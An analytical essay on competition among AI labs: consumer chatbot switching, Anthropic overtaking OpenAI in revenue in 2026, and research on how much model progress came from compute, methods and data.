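Habit probably decides where most of those questions go. Web users can reach a rival by opening another tab, but app users tend to open the app they always open. That fits ChatGPT's much larger share in apps, and Similarweb also suggests that ChatGPT is holding its share better in its own app than on the open web. But the data would look the same if people simply preferred ChatGPT. An experiment could separate habit from preference, for example by paying some ChatGPT users to use Gemini for a month and seeing how many went back.

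Subscriptions keep very few consumers from switching. When Search Engine Land reported that ChatGPT had passed 900 million weekly users, OpenAI had just over 50 million consumer subscribers, so around 94% of users had no subscription to cancel. They would, however, lose their stored history by leaving. Taboga puts this first in a list of barriers to switching, because past conversations, and the information the chatbot has saved from them, don't transfer easily to another company's product. Nobody seems to have measured how much consumers care about this. It would matter more to someone who has discussed a medical condition with ChatGPT for a year than to someone who asks it for recipes. Even the first person can keep the old account while using a new product for other things.

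Default placement ought to help ChatGPT's rivals most, because OpenAI has nothing comparable. Besides Google's AI, EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* lists Microsoft's Copilot in Windows, Grok in the social network X, and Meta AI in Facebook and Instagram. The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* reports that 95% of ChatGPT's users also use Google, so Google's AI can reach nearly all of them.

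Building assistants into popular products has had very uneven results, however. Windows runs on most of the world's personal computers, but only 17% of American adults in Pew's survey used Copilot. Meta claims a billion monthly users for Meta AI, but only 14% of American adults said they used it. Epoch AI points out that some of Meta's billion may have triggered it by accident, though Meta is also stronger outside the United States. Being built in helps people notice an assistant, but Gemini grew fastest when it was widely available and also offered something people wanted, such as the image editor or a better model.

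Brand is the hardest of these influences to isolate. For several years many people called any chatbot "ChatGPT", and the name should matter most to people who start late and don't compare products first. There are many such people. In the OECD team's data, the share of visitors aged 35 and over rose from 38% in February 2024 to 48% two years later. Pew found that 19% of Americans over 65 used ChatGPT and 11% used Gemini. Brand can also drive users away. During the Pentagon protest, people left ChatGPT because of what they thought of OpenAI.

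### The price premium on OpenRouter

The best price data on switching come from developers rather than consumers. OpenRouter is a marketplace that lets programs send requests to models from many companies, and switching models usually means changing one line of code. Taboga cites a study of its traffic from May to September 2025. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens, although customers paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for them, about eight times the $0.23 they paid for open models. Open models came within about 10% of closed models' test scores. The study estimated that moving more work to open models could be worth about $25 billion a year to the world economy.

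Taboga takes the premium as evidence that customers will pay for reliability and integration, and to avoid the trouble of switching. Avoiding that trouble seems the weakest explanation here, because OpenRouter exists to make switching easy. A developer who stays with an expensive model there probably thinks it is better. A 10% difference in test scores can also be worth far more than 10% to someone running an agent on long tasks. Some developers may have stayed because they had not tested the alternatives, or because their prompts worked well with a particular model.

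The closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2026 to 23% in July. Traffic to them nearly tripled in those six months, but traffic to all other models grew more than fifteenfold. The leaders lost share mainly because new use went elsewhere, as happened with ChatGPT's web visits.

Individual firms sometimes switch suppliers completely. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. This would be harder for a firm with more invested in one model. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a theoretical model to show how experience with a supplier's AI model makes it cheaper to keep adapting that model. This makes a business slower to leave, unless the experience is equally useful with a rival's model.

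OpenRouter's customers are unusual, since developers who want only one company's models can buy directly from that company. Its traffic suggests how quickly market shares can change when people compare products on price and quality and can switch in a minute. Consumers can switch almost as easily, but most of them pay nothing and have little reason to compare products.

### Whether first movers usually keep their markets

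*Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) found that the first company in a market seldom stays the leader. It used reports written at the time to reconstruct the history of about 500 brands in 50 product categories. Almost half of the pioneers had failed, and only about one in nine still led its market. The average pioneer had a market share of about 10%. The paper argued that business writers had believed pioneers tend to keep their markets because earlier studies used bad data. Those studies had mostly surveyed companies that still existed, which left out every pioneer that failed, and had let successful companies describe themselves as pioneers.

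ChatGPT was less a pioneer in this sense than what Golder and Tellis call an early leader, the company in front when a market starts to grow quickly. BlenderBot 3 was open to the American public before ChatGPT, and companies had sold simpler chatbots for years. Early leaders did much better than pioneers over the long run, and on average entered the market 13 years after them. That is encouraging for OpenAI, but most of the categories studied were physical consumer goods, whose makers did not have to match a better rival every few months. The study also followed some markets for decades, and by that standard four years is too short to count ChatGPT as a lasting success.

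Google's rise in web search is a closer comparison. Yahoo, Lycos and AltaVista had large audiences when Google launched in 1998. Google ranked pages partly by how many other pages linked to them, which often gave noticeably better results. Users had no stored history to lose and could switch by typing a different address. From 2000 to 2004, Yahoo used Google to supply its search results, which introduced many Yahoo users to Google.

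A chatbot in 2026 has some of the same weaknesses as those early search engines, because its rivals are free and easy to try. But Google's advantage lasted for years, long enough for people to notice it and change their habits. By contrast, each time another lab took first place on the ECI before mid-2026, OpenAI regained it within twelve weeks. The best chatbots may also differ too little on ordinary questions for most people to notice. To repeat Google's success, a rival would need to be obviously better at a common task for a year or two.

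Google has since lost share to ChatGPT rather than to a better search engine. Graphite estimates that Google's share of searches worldwide, including questions people ask chatbots, fell from 89% in 2023 to 71% at the end of 2025, with 20% going to ChatGPT. Visits to search engines had not fallen, but people had begun to take some of their questions to ChatGPT, which they did not at first think of as a search engine. OpenAI could lose its lead in the same way if people started giving tasks to an assistant built into their phone, even if they still opened ChatGPT as often as before.

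## How Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue

OpenAI has lost its revenue lead to Anthropic, the clearest case so far of an AI lab losing a large lead. At the start of 2025, OpenAI's revenue run-rate was more than five times Anthropic's. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic's was about 60% higher than OpenAI's, even though ChatGPT had kept its audience and far fewer people used Claude.

### From $1 billion to the crossover

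OpenAI earned $28 million in 2022. ChatGPT and then GPT-4 raised its run-rate to $1 billion in 2023, according to You and Bye, and Anthropic reached the same level more than a year later. Most of the figures below come from You and Bye. Where they give only a combined total, OpenAI's figure is that total minus Anthropic's. The late-May figure comes from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, and OpenAI's last figure comes from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

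| Date | OpenAI's run-rate | Anthropic's run-rate |
|---|---|---|
| During 2023 | $1 billion | Under $1 billion |
| Start of 2025 | About $5.5 billion | $1 billion |
| August 2025 | $13 billion | – |
| End of 2025 | About $21 billion | $9 billion |
| End of March 2026 | About $28 billion or less | At least $27 billion |
| Late May 2026 | – | $47 billion |
| July to August 2026 | Just over $40 billion | $65 billion |
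| End of October 2026 | About $50 billion | $81 billion |

At the end of March, the two companies' revenues were too close to tell which was higher. By late May, Anthropic was earning more than OpenAI would be in August, so Anthropic probably overtook OpenAI in April.

A run-rate is based on only the last few weeks of revenue, and each company decides how to calculate it. Anthropic scales up 28 days of usage charges and a month of subscriptions to a full year, as EconoTimes explains. Revenue for a completed period is more reliable, and usually much lower when a company is growing fast. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, half its run-rate at the end of that year. OpenAI's was $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

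Revenue for completed quarters shows Anthropic overtaking OpenAI at about the same time. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion, based on figures in Sacra's *Anthropic*, and OpenAI's was about $5.7 billion. For the second quarter, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026) reports $11.6 billion for Anthropic and $6.7 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic's figures come from filings it made with the US securities regulator before it sold shares to the public in November. OpenAI's figures are less certain because they come from unnamed people who described what the company had told investors.

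### A forecast that came true early

Epoch AI had predicted the crossover by extending each company's growth since it first reached $1 billion. Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI 3.4-fold. When two companies grow at steady rates, the smaller one catches up after

ln(ratio of sizes) / ln(ratio of growth rates)

years. At the end of 2025 OpenAI was 2.3 times as large, and Anthropic's growth rate was 2.9 times OpenAI's, which gives 0.8 years, or October 2026. Epoch AI fitted its lines to the whole history of each company instead of starting from those two points, and got August 2026, at a run-rate of about $43 billion. Its 90% interval ran from February 2026 to April 2027.

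There were reasons to expect a later date. Both companies were planning for slower growth, and Epoch AI found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had already slowed to sevenfold a year in July 2025. At that rate, Anthropic would have overtaken OpenAI in December 2026.

Anthropic overtook OpenAI about four months before the central estimate, and Anthropic's faster-than-expected growth accounts for nearly all of the error. At 3.4-fold growth a year, OpenAI's revenue would have risen from $21 billion at the end of 2025 to $43 billion at the end of July, close to the just over $40 billion it had in August. At tenfold growth a year, Anthropic's would have reached $34 billion by the end of July, but it reached $65 billion.

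### Sales through cloud partners

Anthropic's lead looks larger than it is because the two companies count some sales differently. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Mills reports that both methods comply with American accounting rules. The choice depends on which company controls the customer relationship and has to deliver the service.

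The size of Anthropic's adjustment is fairly clear for 2025. 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* cites Reuters' figures from a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus. About 47% of Anthropic's revenue came through Amazon and Google, which kept about 16% of that, or $351 million. Subtracting this amount lowers Anthropic's revenue for the year by 8%.

For OpenAI, Mills explains that an earlier figure of $70 billion was an attempt to restate its $50 billion run-rate by Anthropic's method. That adds 40%. Applying the two adjustments to every period gives these rough comparisons, in billions of dollars, with OpenAI first:

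| Period | Each by its own method | Both without partners' cuts | Both with partners' cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.7 and 4.7 | 5.7 and 4.4 | 8.0 and 4.7 |
| Second quarter | 6.7 and 11.6 | 6.7 and 10.7 | 9.4 and 11.6 |
| Third quarter | 10.0 and 17.0 | 10.0 and 15.7 | 14.0 and 17.0 |
| Run-rate, October | 50 and 81 | 50 and 75 | 70 and 81 |

Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in the second quarter under all three ways of counting revenue. Its lead in the third quarter is 70% by the companies' own methods and 21% if both count what customers paid.

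The comparison that excludes partners' cuts is the more reliable of the two adjusted comparisons. Cloud partners' share of Anthropic's sales had been rising since 2023, when it was 11%, and may well have risen again in 2026. But even if partners had handled every sale in the second quarter and kept 16%, Anthropic would have had $9.7 billion left, well above OpenAI's $6.7 billion.

The 40% for OpenAI is less certain. Citing Bloomberg, 董 reports in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏* that investors who tried to convert the figures decided they had too little information to do it accurately. According to 董 and Parekh, $70 billion is also roughly the run-rate OpenAI expected by the end of the year.

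The best estimate of OpenAI's run-rate by its own method is therefore $50 billion, and a separate figure supports it. 董 reports that OpenAI expected about $35 billion in revenue in 2026. Revenue in the first three quarters was about $22.4 billion, which leaves $12.6 billion for the fourth, or about $50 billion a year.

### What Claude Code did that a chat window could not

A programmer who uses a chatbot has to copy code into the chat, read the reply, paste the new code back into the project and run it. If the code fails, they paste the error message into the chat. The model has no information about the project except what the programmer has pasted in.

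Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025 to take over those steps. It runs on the programmer's computer, inside the project. The programmer describes a task, such as fixing a bug, and Claude Code sends the description to the model with a list of possible actions, such as opening a file, editing it or running a command. The model picks an action. Claude Code carries it out, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. If a test fails, the error message goes straight to the model, which can try something else. When the model picks no further action, the programmer reviews the changes.

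This loop needs a model that can get through many steps without leaving a mistake uncorrected, and small gains in reliability compound over a long task. Claude Code had been out for nine months when Anthropic released Opus 4.5, the model that made it dependable enough for many engineers. OpenAI, by contrast, built ChatGPT around a type of model it was already selling.

Claude Code's revenue run-rate passed $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Inter Capital, an investment site. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Claude Code the biggest catalyst for Anthropic's growth. But $2.5 billion was a modest part of Anthropic's total run-rate, which rose from $9 billion to at least $27 billion that winter. Much of the rest presumably came from companies that used Claude inside their own software, including other coding agents. Inter Capital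 cites surveys in which Claude had 42% to 54% of businesses' coding work and OpenAI had about 21%.

### How a few customers can outweigh millions

Agents use far more computing than chat, and most of what customers pay Anthropic depends on how much they use. Suppose an agent fixes a bug in 100 steps. The model keeps nothing from one step to the next, so Claude Code has to send it the whole record of the work so far each time. If the record starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 at each step, the model reads about 6 million tokens in all. At Opus 5.5's price of $4 per million tokens read, that costs $24. Writing 500 tokens at each step, at $20 per million, adds $1.

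A chat question with 500 tokens in and 500 out costs about one cent on the same model, so fixing the bug costs as much as 2,000 questions. (Anthropic charges less for text that the model has already processed, so the real ratio would be lower, though probably still in the hundreds.)

Someone on a fixed monthly plan pays the same for either, up to a limit, while a company that pays by usage pays different amounts. According to Sacra, Anthropic earned $26.3 billion from usage charges in the first nine months of 2026, or 79% of its revenue, and $6.9 billion from subscriptions.

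Anthropic's revenue is also very concentrated. In the year to September, about 11,900 customers who had each spent at least $100,000 provided $26.1 billion, or 74% of the total. The other 40 million or so customers provided 26%. The average large customer spent about $2.2 million and the average small one about $230, a ratio of more than 9,000 to one. Many large customers are companies with thousands of employees, so the ratio for individual people is much smaller.

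OpenAI's consumer business, by contrast, earns little from each user. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that businesses provided just over half of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter. The rest, less than $5 billion, came from a product with about a billion weekly users, so the average user brought in less than $5 in three months.

Most of Anthropic's growth seems to have come from customers it already had. Its net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, meaning that customers from a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much. Its total sales in the third quarter were about twelve times those of a year before. If the two figures cover similar periods, existing customers accounted for roughly three quarters of the revenue. Anthropic overtook OpenAI mainly because its customers gave Claude more work, and much less because people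 cancelled ChatGPT.

### Other explanations for the crossover

Anthropic had concentrated on businesses from early on, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes its lead mostly to this. According to PitchBook (2026), businesses accounted for 80% of its revenue. Because of this focus, Anthropic already had contracts, cloud partners and a reputation among programmers when demand for agents rose sharply. But the focus can't explain the timing, because Anthropic had the same focus at the start of 2025, when OpenAI was more than five times its size. A better agent would probably have earned much less without those business customers, who had been paying Anthropic only $1 billion a year before it had one.

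OpenAI had divided its attention among many projects. Second Thoughts lists videos, wearable devices, advertising, shopping agents and a social network that failed. OpenAI's revenue grew by only 18% in the second quarter of 2026, which a report cited by PYMNTS attributes to slower growth at ChatGPT. But by August OpenAI was close to its long-term trend again, and Anthropic's $65 billion would have exceeded OpenAI's revenue even if OpenAI had been exactly on that trend. OpenAI's distractions matter more as a missed opportunity, because with more attention to Codex it might have won some of the new demand that went to Claude.

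The dispute with the Pentagon brought Claude a wave of consumer sign-ups in March 2026, but consumers provide too little of Anthropic's revenue for this to explain how it overtook OpenAI. In the first nine months of the year, Anthropic's usage charges alone brought in $26.3 billion, more than OpenAI's entire revenue of about $22.4 billion. Rapid growth had also begun before the sign-ups, with Claude Code's revenue more than doubling in the previous three months.

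The publicity could also have impressed some businesses, but it could equally have frightened some away, because the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic lists the Pentagon among the risks it describes to investors. The net effect on business sales is unknown.

### OpenAI's recovery and Anthropic's difficulties

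OpenAI followed with its own coding agent only a few months later, releasing a command-line version of Codex in April 2025 and a cloud version in May. For most of the following year programmers preferred Claude Code, but by spring 2026 OpenAI had closed much of the gap. Second Thoughts reports that OpenAI had made a flurry of improvements to Codex, that many considered its new model, GPT-5.5, as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.7, and that insiders were switching back to OpenAI for coding and research.

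Anthropic was struggling to serve its customers because demand had outgrown its computing power. Its service went down often, and it tightened usage limits. At least three times, its attempts to free up computing capacity accidentally made Claude Code worse, and one of those faults lasted more than a month. These problems gave customers a reason to try Codex just as it was improving.

OpenAI's revenue then rose nearly 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that OpenAI's sales to businesses more than doubled between July and late September. Blake attributes the growth to coding agents, the GPT-5.6 Sol model, and ChatGPT Work, a version of ChatGPT for longer office tasks.

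Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, slightly below OpenAI's. In *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Nolan (2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million. Revenue would have grown by 52% without them, so they explain little of the slowdown. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown to a period of lower quality in Anthropic's models. He writes that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI announced Astra in September, so it can have had only a small effect on the quarter. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer.

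To keep up with demand, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter renting computing capacity at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts. That spending and $2.0 billion in charges for matching employees' donations turned an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

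Kahn (2026) emphasises in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers are also free to leave. At the end of September, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, less than Anthropic had earned in the previous three months. Five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in 2026. Sacra reports that companies often use both labs' models and move work between them after each release. One of these companies, Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product.

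So far, too few customers have left to stop Anthropic from growing. Its revenue run-rate rose by a quarter between the end of July and the end of October. OpenAI's rose by nearly as much between August and the end of September, but then stayed at about $50 billion through the end of November, and its quarterly results were nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes, which doesn't name its source. If the figures are right, OpenAI's third-quarter recovery stopped the gap from widening in percentage terms but didn't begin to close it.

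### Which premises the crossover supports

The case best supports the premise that a challenger can make the decisive release, one of four behind the argument for sudden overtaking. Anthropic was much smaller than OpenAI when it released Opus 4.5, and it didn't lead the ECI that spring.

The case is also evidence that AI products became sharply more useful, at least for programmers, but use took months to grow. Anthropic's revenue run-rate tripled in the first quarter of 2026 and more than doubled again by the end of July. Since most of the money came from existing customers, the growth came mainly from customers rapidly increasing their use, unlike the rush of new users to ChatGPT in 2022.

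It is less clear whether Anthropic's customers had committed to Claude before OpenAI could match Claude Code. By the spring many insiders thought Codex had nearly caught up, but Anthropic's lead in revenue kept growing for months afterwards. Companies may have built their work around Claude and found it troublesome to switch. But OpenAI's business sales were also growing quickly, so there may have been enough demand for both labs to grow. A year in which demand for coding agents stopped growing would be a better test, because each lab could then gain only at the other's expense.

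OpenAI lost first place even though its run-rate nearly quadrupled between August 2025 and November 2026. ChatGPT also remained by far the most-used chatbot. In MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, the Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott describes Claude as "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform". ChatGPT gained 200 million weekly users in the autumn of 2026, but OpenAI's run-rate hardly changed in October and November, presumably because most of the new users paid nothing.

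## Whether the jumps came from scale or from new methods

Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI when it released the model that made Claude Code dependable, so its success seems to have come from better methods rather than scale. Yet researchers who study why language models have improved often attribute most of the improvement to scale. Both explanations could be right, because these researchers mostly explain gains in test scores, and a product can become much more useful while its model's scores hardly change.

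Scale here means more training compute, which a lab usually uses to train a larger model on more text. A new method changes how a lab builds, trains or runs a model so that the same compute and data give better results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats data as a third input, alongside compute and algorithms. Researchers disagree about how much of the progress attributed to methods came from improvements in data.

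### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers compare a new method with added compute by asking how much more compute the old method would need to do equally well. They call this the compute-equivalent gain. If the old method takes 100 units of compute to reach a certain score and the new one takes 25, the gain is fourfold. A lab's "effective compute" is the compute it actually uses multiplied by this gain.

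Each tenfold increase in compute tends to add a similar amount of capability, so it makes sense to divide the credit between compute and methods on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a lab trains its next model with five times as much compute, about a year's growth for the largest training runs, and its methods become three times as efficient. Effective compute rises 15-fold. More compute gets ln 5 / ln 15 = 59% of the credit, and better methods get 41%.

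The figure for methods is the weak point. Researchers can't observe efficiency directly, so they usually estimate it as the improvement left over after accounting for compute. Anson Ho collected the published estimates in an essay for Epoch AI, and their error ranges run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Using those two figures instead of the threefold gain would put methods' share of the credit at 6% or 78%.

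Labs rarely publish their training compute, and comparing just a few models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve 244 million-fold in a year. More careful estimates of the yearly rate still disagree widely. A 2024 paper that Ho co-wrote put it at threefold, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests a much higher rate. Ho's best guess is now tenfold, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold.

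### A study of 809 models

Instead of comparing a few models, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. The three MIT researchers recorded each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects, after correcting for lucky guesses. They calculated training compute as six operations for each parameter and each token of training text. Then they fitted this equation:

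ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *c* + *period* + *developer* + *ε*

The left side is the log-odds of the score *y*, which is 0 for a score of 50% and about 1.4 for 80%. On the right, *a* is a constant, *c* is training compute, and *b* is how much a tenfold increase in compute adds to the log-odds. The *period* term measures progress that all developers share, and the *developer* term measures what one company does better than others with the same compute. The last term, *ε*, is the remainder specific to the individual model.

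Mertens and colleagues found that *b* is 0.79. Shared progress added 0.69 between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. They converted this gain into compute by calculating 10^(0.69/0.79), which is about 7.5. So a model from the first period would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to match one from the last.

The equation also shows what such a gain is worth in test scores. A score of 20% has log-odds of −1.39. Adding 0.69 brings that to −0.69, which is a score of 33%. Here are the same sums for the other differences in the study:

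| Difference in effective compute | Size | A score of 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Progress shared by all developers | 7.5-fold | 33% |
| A developer's efficient models (90th percentile) against its inefficient ones (10th) | 41-fold | 47% |
| The most efficient developer against small developers | 61-fold | 51% |
| Growth in the best models' training compute | 5,000-fold | 82% |

Differences in method are large, but the growth in compute was far larger. The best model in the data scored 30% in the first period (Llama 2 70B) and 85% in the last (GPT-4.5). In log-odds, compute added 2.9 to the score, shared progress 0.7 and the developer's own methods 0.3. GPT-4.5 scored 1.3 lower than expected for an OpenAI model with that much compute, which offset part of these gains. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier.

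Methods mattered more for small models. The compute that a major developer needed to score 15% fell 50-fold over the period, and shared progress and the developers' own methods contributed about equally. Nvidia and Microsoft had the largest efficiency advantages, and neither has led the ECI since GPT-4 came out. By the same conversion, OpenAI is about ten times as efficient as a small developer, Anthropic nine times and Google six times, but the errors are so wide that the order means little.

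The 80% to 90% estimate depends on some doubtful choices. Llama 2 70B, its starting point, was not really at the frontier, since GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and scores 12 points higher in an Epoch AI table of ECI scores. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Compute therefore grew about 190-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, compared with 5,000-fold from Llama 2. The value of *b* also falls as models get larger. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, tenfold compute adds only 0.47, and shared progress adds 0.80. With both changes, compute contributes about 1.1, or 57% of the combined gain. This is a rough calculation from a regression on 61 models, but it suggests that 80% to 90% is near the top of the plausible range.

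Mertens and colleagues had to rely on an outside analyst's estimates of compute for the largest closed models. They repeated the analysis without those models and still found that scale mattered most at the frontier. Scale also mattered most on a mathematics benchmark, although shared progress was faster there, at 11-fold.

They also left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because their compute figures don't include what a model uses while it reasons. With those models included, scale explained less of the progress at the frontier, though it was still the largest factor. GPT-4.5 was the best model in the data only because o1 was left out. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-4.5 scores 137 on the ECI, while o1, released two months earlier, scores 142.

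### Methods that help more at larger scale

The equation treats a better method as a fixed multiplier, the same for a small lab as for a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The paper that Ho co-wrote had estimated that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the improvements responsible.

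The team began with ablations of the main refinements to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. An ablation removes or swaps one part of a model and measures how much more compute the model then needs to perform as well. Most refinements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Combining the tested improvements, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate results would have predicted 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. Including other researchers' estimates for changes the team couldn't test brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

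Most of the missing gain appeared when they varied the amount of compute. For both designs, loss falls roughly as a power of compute, *C*^(−*k*), after subtracting the part that no model could remove. The Transformer has the larger *k*, so its loss falls faster. It follows that the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain is proportional to

*C*^(1 − *k*(LSTM) / *k*(Transformer))

and grows by the same factor every time compute rises tenfold. In the experiments, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching one level of loss and 29 times as efficient at reaching a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this to 352-fold at the scale of 2023, for Transformers trained the way labs first scaled them up.

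Another improvement of this kind corrected that early recipe. With a fixed amount of compute, a lab can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. An influential 2020 analysis favoured larger models, but DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. The correction makes little difference for small models, but by 2023 models were large enough that it improved efficiency 3.7-fold.

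These two scale-dependent changes account for 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. Progress that looked like a steady stream of discoveries may have come mostly from labs scaling up two old ones. The measured pace also depends on which model is used as the baseline. In a series of ever-larger Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which runs only part of the model for each token, the efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, while the gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold.

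In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different small model. Josephson reports a 3.5-fold gain from three refinements that help at any size, compared with a 10-fold to 50-fold gain from the Transformer at large scale. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, is another method whose benefit depends on scale. It did almost nothing for the small models on which its inventor tested it in 2019, but became important once models were big enough to run short of memory.

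The main weakness of Gundlach and colleagues' result is that they trained models of at most 29 million parameters and projected the trend across about five orders of magnitude. They may not have found the best settings for LSTMs, which few people have tried to scale up. But the two changes still explain most of the gain if the difference in slope is 25% larger or smaller. The reconstruction also falls short of the original estimate by a factor of 6.5. That gap could come from better data, many small improvements or an error in the slope.

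Scale might matter more than they found. They treated mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which its advantage grows with compute, to 7-fold in one and 20-fold in the other. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large scale because labs were scaling up. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look harder for methods that work at a constant scale, and find more of them.

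This affects what the 80% to 90% means. The models that Mertens and colleagues studied were presumably nearly all Transformers, so *b* already includes the Transformer's advantage at scale. With a 2012 design, 5,000 times as much compute would have produced a smaller improvement. Gains that also needed a method invented in 2017 therefore count as gains from compute in their equation.

### Better data

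Better data may explain much of the rest. Ho points out that if efficiency had improved tenfold a year, training would have become a million times more efficient between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 nearly six years later, but that the two models' designs don't look different enough to explain such a gain. Meanwhile, labs moved from barely filtered web pages to carefully chosen text, much of it written by experts or by other models.

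Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance for 3% of the training compute. That overstates the saving, because the larger model had to be trained first. Distillation therefore helps more with reducing the compute needed for existing capabilities than with producing new ones.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from better data with those from better model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained small models using combinations of these recipes and texts, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text was equivalent to increasing compute 12-fold, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe was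 equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase.

If these gains were fully independent, upgrading both would give a 44-fold gain. Patel and Han measured a combined gain of 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. That is barely more than the gain from the new text alone, so the exact split deserves little weight.

Patel and Han also warn that a better recipe is valuable partly because it makes large training runs possible. Without improvements in stability, a run with thousands of times more compute might fail, and a small experiment would never reveal that. Good data may also matter less for large models, because they can learn from poor text and still have room to learn something better. Forethought cites a paper in which filtering data helps when compute is scarce, but not filtering is best when there is enough compute.

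*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) estimates that the core training method has improved less than tenfold since 2018, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. It checks this against nanochat, a model that matches GPT-2 for $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. The 600-fold saving could be 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better training methods, 2.5-fold from more efficient software and 8-fold from better data, though many other combinations would give the same total.

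A reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, compares families of published models by their scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. It finds a gain of more than tenfold without distillation or text written by other models. This is evidence against the view that all the progress came from imitating larger models, but the newer families could still have been trained on better human text.

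Better data is a third way for a lab to improve its models. A lab can buy expert-written examples for far less than a new data centre costs, and it doesn't need to invent a new method. Ho thinks better data is also the more likely explanation for recent progress, because capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

### How labs train reasoning models

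The largest change in method since ChatGPT was the reasoning model, which labs train on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

In one common version, the model attempts each problem several times, and the program compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Suppose it makes eight attempts and two are right. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. The program reinforces the two right attempts, which are 0.75 above average, and slightly discourages the six wrong ones. No person has to mark the reasoning, and the model can discover approaches that nobody showed it.

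If all eight attempts fail, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing. A model with a 25% chance of solving the problem fails all eight times in only 10% of groups, compared with 99% for a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance. The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes, and scale is one way to get one. Forethought cites several studies in which small models stopped improving under this training much sooner than large ones.

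Ho suggests that reasoning training and RLHF would both have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2. That goes too far for RLHF, because people preferred an InstructGPT model slightly smaller than GPT-2 to the original GPT-3. Writing what someone asked for takes less ability than solving a hard problem by trial and error.

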